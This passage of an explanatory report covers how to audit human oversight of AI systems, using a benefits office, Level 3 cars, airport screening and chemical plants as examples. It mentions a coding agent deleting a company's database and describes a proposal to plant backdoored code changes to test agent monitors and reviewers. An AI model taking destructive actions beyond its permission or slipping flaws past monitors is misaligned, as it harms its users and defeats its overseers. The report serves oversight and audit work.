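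The takeover request also benefits the maker, because responsibility then begins to return to the driver. A maker could issue requests whenever the system's confidence is slightly low, which would protect the company but leave drivers with more sudden handovers. To prevent this, the law has to keep the maker responsible until the driver has had a realistic chance to take over. The UK Act partly does this by continuing to protect the driver for a set period after the request, though how much this helps depends on how long that period is.

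The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives victims another way to seek compensation. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A third party's mistake that contributed to the harm does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim, so a pedestrian hit by a defective car could claim full compensation from the maker even if the driver was inattentive. The maker could still try to recover part of it from the driver.

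The directive leaves a large gap for coding agents. It covers the destruction of personal data, such as a home folder of family photographs, but not data that people use for work. If an agent deletes a company's database, the company mostly has to rely on its contract with the toolmaker. A clause that makes the customer responsible for reviewing every action protects the toolmaker even when nobody could review them all.

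A dispute over a Level 3 crash depends heavily on the car's own data. German law requires the car to record when control passed between the system and the driver and when the system requested a takeover. These records show who was supposed to be driving at impact, but not whether that person could reach the pedals or had understood what was in front of the car.

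## Checking the design and the records

Before a live test, an auditor can often tell from a product's design whether a person could take over, for example whether a driver could reach the pedals. The auditor may work for the maker, the employer or a regulator, and needs access to the product, its settings, its logs and the people who use it.

### Six questions

The auditor asks whether each of the six conditions for a rescue is met. The policy document doesn't count as evidence, because the auditor is checking whether it is true.

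| Condition | Question | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | What signal reaches the person when something is wrong? | The screen or alert for a faulty case next to the one for a normal case |
| Understanding | What is on the screen when the person decides? | A walk-through at the person's own desk or seat |
| Working controls | Which control changes the outcome? | Past interventions, followed through to their effect |
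| Authority | Who may use it, and what happens to people who do? | Account permissions, job descriptions, targets and appraisals |
| Time | How many seconds or minutes remain before harm? | The time available and a measured time for doing the task properly |
| Skill | When did the person last do the task unaided? | Dated records of unaided work and its results |

Manheim and Homewood want developers to write much of this down in advance. Their template for documenting supervision includes the risks it addresses, the conditions that make it feasible, the ways it can fail and a plan for reviewing it. The feasibility conditions help an auditor most. If the document states that a clerk has at least eight minutes per decision, the auditor can compare that with the log. A statement that a clerk reviews every decision doesn't show whether the review is any good.

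### A benefits clerk's screen, button and job

Suppose an AI system in a benefits office recommends whether to pay, cut or refuse each claim. Office policy requires a clerk to review every recommendation before it takes effect, and one clerk handles 240 a day.

The recommendations arrive in a single queue and all look alike. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) gives examples of errors a person could catch. A misplaced comma can make an amount look fraudulent, and an address field may be empty because the person's address is protected. The auditor can look up past cases like these and check whether anything on the screen made them stand out.

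For each claim, the clerk sees a recommendation and a risk score, such as 0.5. The Dutch draft points out that the score means little without its basis or other scores to compare it with. It also warns that people give extra weight to what they see first, so a "potential fraudster" label at the top can influence how the clerk reads everything below it. The draft suggests going through the process with a reviewer to see what is on their screen. An auditor who only read the manual might not discover that the claimant's payslips are in a different program.

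*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them, including confirming that an operator can take control at any time. In the benefits office, where the clerk can click "disagree", the auditor could take 20 past disagreements and look up what the claimants received. If an overnight update restored the system's amounts, the button is a pseudo-option.

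Permissions show whether the clerk may disagree with the system, but not how much effort disagreeing takes or whether it harms the clerk's career. Agreeing may take one click, while disagreeing takes a form and a supervisor's signature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers give a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, which makes the effort more equal. It adds that where the employer measures throughput, overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career. The auditor should therefore check whether the clerk's appraisal counts cases per day.

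Finally, the clerk joined after the system arrived and has never decided a claim alone. The clerk may have the skill, but the office has no evidence of it.

### Two minutes per case

An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, so the clerk has two minutes for each of the 240 cases. With an hour of breaks and meetings, that falls to 105 seconds.

The clerk also has to finish before the decision takes effect. If 100 cases arrive at 4 p.m. and the office sends out payments at 5 p.m., the clerk has 36 seconds for each.

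Whether two minutes is enough depends on how long a proper check takes. The Dutch draft says that no single figure is right for every kind of decision, and times from other work are only a rough guide. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, for instance, needed 33 seconds for a detailed prompt, but that is little help in estimating the time for a benefit claim that involves payslips, a tenancy agreement and several rules. The auditor therefore has to measure the time in the office, for example by having experienced clerks check 50 randomly chosen closed cases with no quota.

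Suppose a clerk has eight hours to check 240 cases, and a proper check takes eight minutes on average. Checking every case properly would take 32 hours, so the clerk can properly check at most 60, or a quarter. If the clerk can't tell in advance which cases contain errors, about three quarters of the errors will get no proper check.

The office might reply, perhaps correctly, that most cases are simple. If 200 cases take 30 seconds each and 40 take nine and a half minutes each, the total is eight hours, but the average is two minutes, not eight. The auditor should use the average of a random sample rather than the median. The median here is 30 seconds, and multiplying it by all 240 cases would put the day's work at two hours.

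A car can fail the same comparison when tested with nobody in it. If a folded steering wheel takes six seconds to return and a sudden hazard leaves only five, even an alert driver can't steer around the hazard.

### What logs can show

Case counts for each reviewer show overload that an office average hides. If two clerks average 120 cases a day, one may have handled 200 and the other 40.

Review times can show that nobody read a case. If the documents take 20 seconds to open and the clerk approved the recommendation after six seconds, the clerk can't have looked at them. A long review time proves less, because the case may have stayed open over lunch. The auditor should also separate the times by recommendation. In the ICO's recruitment example, an overall average would have hidden how briefly the manager looked at low-scoring candidates.

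A coding agent's settings and session logs show when approval prompts were off, which is enough to disprove a claim that a developer approves every command.

Overrides are harder to interpret. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that write, defend and test software, compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. By its standard, an operator who never overrides a machine that is known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". That is too strict when the operator has seen few cases. If the machine errs once in 1,000 cases and the operator has seen 200, there is an 82% chance that the machine made no errors in those cases. If it errs in 1% of cases and the operator has seen 1,000, it has almost certainly made errors, and an operator who never overrode it missed them all.

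A low override rate can also be damning when it isn't zero. If e is the share of cases that are harmful and r is the share the reviewer rejects, then

catch rate ≤ r / e

because the reviewer can't stop more harmful cases than they reject in total. Someone who rejects 0.2% of cases when 1% are harmful stops at most a fifth of the harmful ones, even if every rejection is correct.

### The rejection-rate trap

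A rejection rate above that limit doesn't show that the reviewer is doing well. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and each rejects 30:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Harmful requests stopped | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 20 of 990 | 29 of 990 |
| Rejection rate | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 10% |

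A and B look identical on a dashboard of rejection rates. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts, and those rejections could come from people like A or people like B. Someone rejecting 30 requests at random would stop at least one harmful request about a quarter of the time, so B may not be reading the requests at all.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models as the overseers, separately measures the share of errors an overseer rejects and the share of correct recommendations it rejects. The study also records whether the overseer names the rule that was broken, since a generally suspicious overseer will reject some errors by luck. An auditor can check a clerk's written reasons in the same way.

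A high rejection rate may mean that the system is bad, but it can have other causes. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed oversight jobs may override outputs to feel needed. If managers set a target for overrides, clerks can meet it by rejecting harmless cases. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining such figures with a close reading of individual cases.

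To tell A from B, somebody has to re-examine the requests they approved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of these approvals. B approved 970 requests, nine of them harmful, and a 10% sample has a 39% chance of containing none of the nine. The auditor has to check about 270 requests for a 95% chance of finding at least one, which takes 36 hours at eight minutes per request. The auditor also has to be better at spotting errors than B was. Planting errors often takes less work, because the auditor already knows where they are.

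A more detailed log of what reviewers do would not solve the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. When they missed a hidden defect, they had run tests and inspected outputs but had not produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed it. They were about equally confident on every task, even though their success at finding the defect varied substantially from task to task. Neither a count of tests run nor a questionnaire about confidence would have identified the failures.

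A low number of complaints is also weak evidence of good decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may not know how to object or may fear the consequences. At the benefits office, better evidence would be how many appeals succeed and whether a different person decides them.

### How researchers' criteria compare

Researchers largely agree on what an overseer needs, but they group the requirements differently:

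| Six conditions | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues | *Builder, Defender, Breaker* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, understanding | Knowledge of the situation | Information that is available, detected and correctly interpreted | Information, vigilance |
| Working controls, authority | Causal power | Ability to act, and an action that is feasible | A tested way to halt the system |
| Time | A factor that can undermine knowledge and causal power | Part of several conditions | A condition of its own |
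| Skill | A factor that supports the other conditions | Part of the ability to act | Ability to do the task unaided |

The benefits clerk would do badly under all three, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes the reason easiest to prove. It requires the time available to exceed the time a competent reviewer needs, and compares the median review time with that limit. Sterz and colleagues explain that a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and that a person can't use an override that is available for only a split second.

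Sterz and colleagues also consider whether the person overseeing the system wants to do the job properly, which an inspection of screens and buttons can miss. Their example is an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates and prevent unfairness. If the only way to correct an unfair score is to invite someone who looks less suitable, the two duties conflict. An auditor can find such conflicts in job descriptions and targets.

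Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who oversees what, with which tools and under which rules. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two people were officially responsible for oversight and each might leave it to the other. The trials show that the template can uncover design flaws, but they don't show that a well-completed template predicts good oversight.

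None of these criteria sets a minimum level of effectiveness. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave the threshold open. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if an audit accepts justifications that the company thought up afterwards. An auditor can limit this by setting the required time and catch rate before looking at the logs.

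Langer and colleagues compare two kinds of compliance test. The first is a checklist, which takes little effort. Their sample items are that overseers know they tend to trust AI too much, have had adequate training and have a stop button. The benefits office could tick all three after a one-hour course, and the clerk would still have only two minutes per case. Adding an item on workload would help, but such a list could be extended indefinitely. The second kind of test measures whether overseers detect and correct errors. This gives much better evidence, but it requires time and research expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace or to the next version of the system.

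They suggest combining the two, for instance by running an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear result. But a fallback that exists only in the documentation can still get a clear pass on a checklist, so a good score doesn't justify skipping the test where errors could do serious harm.

### Regulators' checklists

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is for EU institutions that want to assess themselves. Among other things, it asks whether they:

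- set a maximum workload for each shift;
- measure operators' reaction times;
- record and analyse every override;
- check a fixed share of the decision logs, such as 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes;
- periodically test how operators decide without the system;
- reconsider the oversight procedure whenever the system changes.

These are good questions, but a maximum of 240 cases a day would satisfy the first. The EDPS says that the checklist is not a formal compliance test, and that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into use until its makers have fixed it.

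The Dutch draft has a better question about workload: how much time do reviewers usually have, and how does this relate to the nature of the decision? To answer it, the office has to justify the two minutes. The Dutch government's website Digital Government announced the authority's guidelines in July 2025.

The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit guidance, calls for a manageable caseload, a log of overrides with reasons, and reviewers who are independent enough to influence senior managers. It also says that organisations should record target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances in their test plans, which makes it harder to declare any result a success afterwards. An internal ICO audit toolkit lists each control with the risk it addresses and suggested evidence, such as job descriptions and minutes of meetings. Such documents show that somebody has been given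 the job but don't establish whether that person can do it.

By checking the design and the records, the ICO could tell that some of the human review in recruitment was nominal, without knowing how many good candidates the managers had wrongly rejected. Its findings draw on engagement with over 30 employers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

### Findings that settle the matter

A fallback fails if any one condition is missing. It can't pass at this stage even if the records show every condition is met, because documents and logs don't show what the person would do about a real error.

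| Finding | Verdict before any live test |
|---|---|
| The override doesn't change the payment | Fail |
| The clerk's account can't overrule the system | Fail |
| A proper check takes eight minutes on average, and the clerk has two | Fail |
| The rejection rate is far below the known rate of harmful errors | Fail |
| The clerk has no record of unaided work | Open |
| The rejection rate is 3% and the known error rate is 1% | Open |
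| The clerk has a training certificate and a working override | Open |

A fail applies to the human fallback under these conditions of use, not necessarily to the whole product. The benefits office could employ four clerks instead of one, or limit the queue to 60 cases a day. It could also make wrong decisions easy to reverse and stop claiming that a person checks each one.

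## Testing a fallback with drills and planted errors

Suppose the benefits office hires three more clerks, so that each clerk reviews 60 recommendations a day and has eight minutes for each one. The clerks may now have enough time to act as a fallback, but nobody has seen what they do when the AI is wrong or unavailable. An auditor can find out by planting errors among their ordinary cases and switching the AI off. The office needs both tests, because a clerk who calculates benefits correctly by hand may still approve the AI's mistaken recommendations without reading them.

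### Fake weapons in airport baggage

Airports have tested their security officers with planted errors for decades. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then records whether the officer at the screen reports it. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reports that the US aviation regulator introduced the software hoping it would make officers more diligent. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 remark by Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

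The best evidence comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, which analysed almost 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. The software added a fake threat to the X-ray images of 2.9% of cabin bags. A screener who suspected something pressed a button and immediately learned whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener had to inspect the image again with the fake threat removed, since the bag could also contain a real weapon.

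The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who were better at finding fake threats were also better at finding real items, so the fake threats measure a relevant ability. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the fake ones. Someone who catches 90% of planted threats therefore probably catches fewer than 90% of real ones.

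### Why people miss rare errors

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 29 publications that compared searches for rare targets with searches in which about half the cases contained one. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there (g = −1.80), but they did not reliably become worse at telling a target from a harmless object. In some experiments, making targets rarer raised the share of targets that people missed from 10% to 30% or 40%. Small studies reported the largest shifts, so the average may be exaggerated.

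Most of these experiments used targets in 2% to 5% of cases, but many real dangers are rarer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting extremely rare items. An auditor who plants an error in every fifth recommendation will therefore overestimate how many errors people catch in normal use if only one recommendation in 100 is normally wrong.

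Planting errors can also change the vigilance that the auditor is trying to measure. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which screeners inspected five sets of bags, and only the fourth set contained many weapons. They found a larger share of the weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. An office that plants errors for a month and then stops may have measured vigilance that soon disappears. It can avoid this by permanently planting errors at a low rate, as airports do.

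### Setting up a planted-error test

The auditor at the benefits office should start from mistakes the AI has made, such as those that claimants exposed on appeal. The planted errors should include omissions as well as wrong information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. Human reviewers may have different blind spots, but a test without omissions could easily fail to reveal a serious blind spot.

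The next step is to make the errors harmless. The auditor can invent a claimant, with payslips and a tenancy agreement, and attach a wrong recommendation. The payment software must block these case numbers whatever the clerk clicks. Before the test, the auditor should approve a few planted cases and confirm that no money or letters leave the office. For a coding agent, the planted error can be a defective code change that the software cannot merge into the product. Anthropic took a similar precaution in its study of 1,053 testers.

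The clerks should know that the office plants errors, but not when or in which cases. Airport screeners work under the same arrangement. The clerks' supervisor shouldn't have the list of planted errors either, because a supervisor who wants a good result could warn them.

For each planted case, the auditor records whether the clerk stopped it, the reason the clerk gave, and how long the clerk had been working. False alarms matter too, because a clerk who rejects everything catches every error. Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, make the same point about NASA inspectors who look for cracks in spacecraft parts, so NASA also tests inspectors on parts without flaws. The office can measure false alarms by adding invented claims with correct recommendations.

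The airport in Buser and colleagues' study could not measure false alarms properly because its records did not separate mistaken alarms from justified ones, such as an alarm for a bottle over the liquid limit.

### Comparing results by time on shift

EU rules let screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, to keep their performance from declining. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a four-month field study in which a group of screeners worked for up to an hour at a time. Their catch rate fell over the session only when they had to inspect many images per minute. Screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and they stopped after 35 minutes on average, so the result doesn't show that everyone can work for an hour.

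CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, summarised an earlier airport study in which the catch rate began to fall after only ten minutes when the workload was high. The auditor should therefore compare results by time and workload. In the benefits office, this means spreading the planted cases over the day and including the busy hour before payments go out.

Recording false alarms helps explain a decline in catches. In Buser's field study, screeners also sent fewer bags for a manual search as the session went on. This suggests they had become less willing to raise an alarm, not necessarily less able to recognise a weapon. A clerk who catches fewer errors in the afternoon but raises fewer false alarms may have changed in the same way. If false alarms go up while catches go down, the clerk is probably having more trouble telling good recommendations from bad ones.

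### How many errors to plant

NASA requires inspectors of critical parts to detect 90% of flaws of a given size, with 95% confidence. One accepted way to demonstrate this uses at least 29 flawed specimens. The number comes from a short calculation. If an inspector's true catch rate were exactly 90%, the chance of finding all 29 would be

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

or 4.7%. With a lower catch rate, the chance would be smaller still. A perfect score on 29 therefore supports a catch rate above 90% at 95% confidence, while a perfect score on 28 just falls short (5.2%). If the inspector misses one flaw, the test needs 46:

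| Catch rate to demonstrate | Planted errors needed if the person misses none | If the person misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The auditor has to choose the number of planted errors in advance. If the auditor plants 29 errors and adds 17 more only if the clerk misses one, a clerk who really catches 90% of errors has two chances to pass, with a combined probability of about 7%.

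A miss doesn't prove that the clerk is bad, either. Someone who catches 95% of errors will catch all 29 planted errors only 23% of the time. The office could conclude with the same confidence that the clerk's true catch rate is below 90% only if the clerk missed at least seven of the 29. With one to six misses, the test can't show whether the rate is above or below 90%.

If the auditor plants errors in 1% of cases, the four clerks together will see 29 in about 12 working days. But a perfect team score is weak evidence about any one clerk, because each sees only about seven of them. Catching seven out of seven shows only that a clerk's catch rate is above 65%. Testing each clerk on 29 errors would take about 48 working days.

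Ranking people takes even more data, because some planted errors are harder than others. Buser and colleagues found that airports need about 100 fake threats per screener before 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners. If a low score has consequences for the screener, they recommend at least 80%, which took 214 fake threats on average.

The same arithmetic applies to takeover requests. To show that fewer than 2% of drivers respond too late, a carmaker would need 149 takeovers in a row without a late one. These should come from 149 different drivers, because people get faster with practice. The requests can be false alarms on an empty road, so the car can keep driving safely if nobody responds.

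*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that AI companies test the staff who check their own agents. The companies would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. The report notes that US clinical laboratories already have to analyse samples whose results the regulator knows and the laboratory doesn't. Apollo has tested some of the automatic monitors in this way, but according to the report, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

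Anthropic's staff review about 50 records of agent activity a week, so a test with 29 planted flaws, at one a week, would take more than half a year. The auditor would also have to place the flaws directly in the reviewers' queue, because a monitor that missed most of them would pass on too few to test the reviewers.

### A drill with the AI switched off

A proposal for chemical plants sets a demanding standard for drills: staff should be able to run the plant safely for 72 hours without AI. In most plants that use it, AI recommends settings or filters alarms, although in a 35-day trial by the companies Yokogawa and JSR it controlled part of a plant directly. A drill would go through five steps:

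| Step | What happens | What the auditor records |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sensor data look wrong, the controls start to swing, or an operator distrusts the AI | Time from the first sign to the decision |
| Authority | The operator at the console switches the AI off, and the shift supervisor decides for how long | Whether anyone waited for permission |
| Time to safe manual control | Operators bring the process within its limits, for example in 30 minutes | Time from the trigger until the process is stable |
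| Error rate | Operators run the process by hand | Limits exceeded and alarms missed, compared with normal operation |
| Return to service | Engineers find the cause, and the AI only gives advice at first | Whether operators notice when its advice is wrong |

The proposal includes a hypothetical scenario. After three years of working well, an AI system starts to recommend settings that make a distillation column unstable. Staff expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes of switching the AI off, but they take considerably longer. The newer operators don't know the normal manual settings, and one has run the column without the AI only in training. This is a plausible prediction, given how skills fade, but no plant has produced these results.

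Three days is a somewhat arbitrary length, but unlike a single afternoon, it covers nine eight-hour shifts, including nights and weekends, when the most experienced engineers are at home. Still, nine successful shifts in a row suggest only that the success rate per shift is above about 72%, and they are weaker evidence if the same crew works several of them.

Airline pilots already practise automation failures regularly in simulators. Removing the automation in steps, as Casner and colleagues did, can show which skill has faded, but switching everything off at once may not.

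Many hospitals rehearse working on paper in case their computers fail. These drills test whether staff can find the forms and reach the laboratory, but not whether doctors can still make a diagnosis without AI. The Polish colonoscopy study, which measured detection on days without AI, came closer to testing that.

A drill in the benefits office would mainly reveal a shortage of time. If deciding a claim from scratch takes 20 minutes, four clerks can decide 96 a day, while 240 arrive. After three days without the AI, 432 claimants would be waiting. The clerks couldn't catch up once the AI returned, because their ordinary reviews already fill the day. Even if they decided claims accurately during the drill, the office would still need a plan for the claims that can't wait.

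### Objections to testing

People who expect a test may be more careful than usual. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that planted flaws probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work. Permanent testing at a low rate reduces this problem, because people can't stay unusually careful for months. The auditor can also compare the results with real errors discovered later, for instance through appeals. If clerks catch 95% of planted errors but approved most of the recommendations that claimants later overturned, the planted errors are probably too easy to spot.

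Planted errors can also look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners inspect 600 images from an airport. About one fake threat in six looked wrong, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the objects around it. Such flaws made threats easier to find, but the overall effect was small. They estimate that without these flaws, screeners would have missed 12.8% of the fake threats instead of 11.7%. They recommend projecting threats into moderately full bags, where they look more natural. After a test, an office can ask clerks which cases they thought were planted, and replace any they recognised by something other than the error.

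More worrying, staff may come to treat every suspicious case as a test. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener may assume a bag is safe once the software reports that it contains no fake threat. They recommend frequent covert tests with real objects, which the software doesn't announce.

Planted errors take little time to review once the auditor has prepared them. Reviewing 29 at eight minutes each takes just under four hours. Switching off the AI takes more resources and can cause harm, since operators may make mistakes that the AI would have prevented. An industrial plant can begin with a discussion exercise, move on to a simulator, and then switch off the AI for one unit at a quiet time, with the automatic emergency shutdown still on. But each precaution makes the drill less like a real emergency, and no known method removes all the risk while keeping the drill fully realistic.

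Finally, planted errors may train staff to catch mainly the kinds of errors that are planted. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planting targets in students' search tasks helped the students find more of the real ones. But the benefit was largest for targets that matched the ones planted most often, and it may not extend to different ones. Clerks who are mostly tested with misplaced commas could become very good at finding them and still overlook a missing payslip.

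Airports have a similar problem. Buser and colleagues found that the catch rate rose over the four years, but they could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the pictures, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of them every year. An outside auditor can reduce the problem by choosing the errors, keeping them secret and including some kinds that never appear in training. There is no known remedy for a kind of error that neither the company nor the auditor has thought of.

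### What to do after a failed test

Screeners who score below a threshold often have to take extra training and pass an examination before they return to the X-ray machine. Retraining makes sense when one reviewer in a good team is weak. If all four clerks miss the same errors, the cause is more likely to be the screen, the workload or the information they get, and the office should change those.

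Planting more errors does not reliably help people catch real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people examine each scan. A second clerk could also help in the benefits office, although two clerks with the same information may overlook the same missing payslip.

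After a redesign, the auditor has to repeat the test with new errors and report every attempt. A clerk who catches 90% of errors on average has a 38% chance of catching all 29 planted errors at least once in ten attempts.

If a redesign would take too long, the office can restrict the AI to decisions where the clerks passed the test or where a mistake is easy to reverse. For example, it could let the AI recommend small increases but not refusals. A carmaker whose customers respond too slowly after watching films could disable the built-in films, or allow automated driving only where the car can stop safely by itself.

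The office also has to deal with decisions it has already made. It handles 240 cases a day, or about 60,000 a year. If 1% of a year's recommendations were harmful, that is 600 cases. If the clerks caught 60% of those, the other 240 people received a wrong decision, and the office should look for them.

If neither a redesign nor a restriction works, the office has to stop claiming that its clerks are a fallback. It should delete the sentence saying that a clerk checks every recommendation, tell claimants that the AI makes the decision (where the law allows this), and give them a quick way to challenge it. This is acceptable only if the AI is safe enough without the clerks. Otherwise the office has to stop using the AI.
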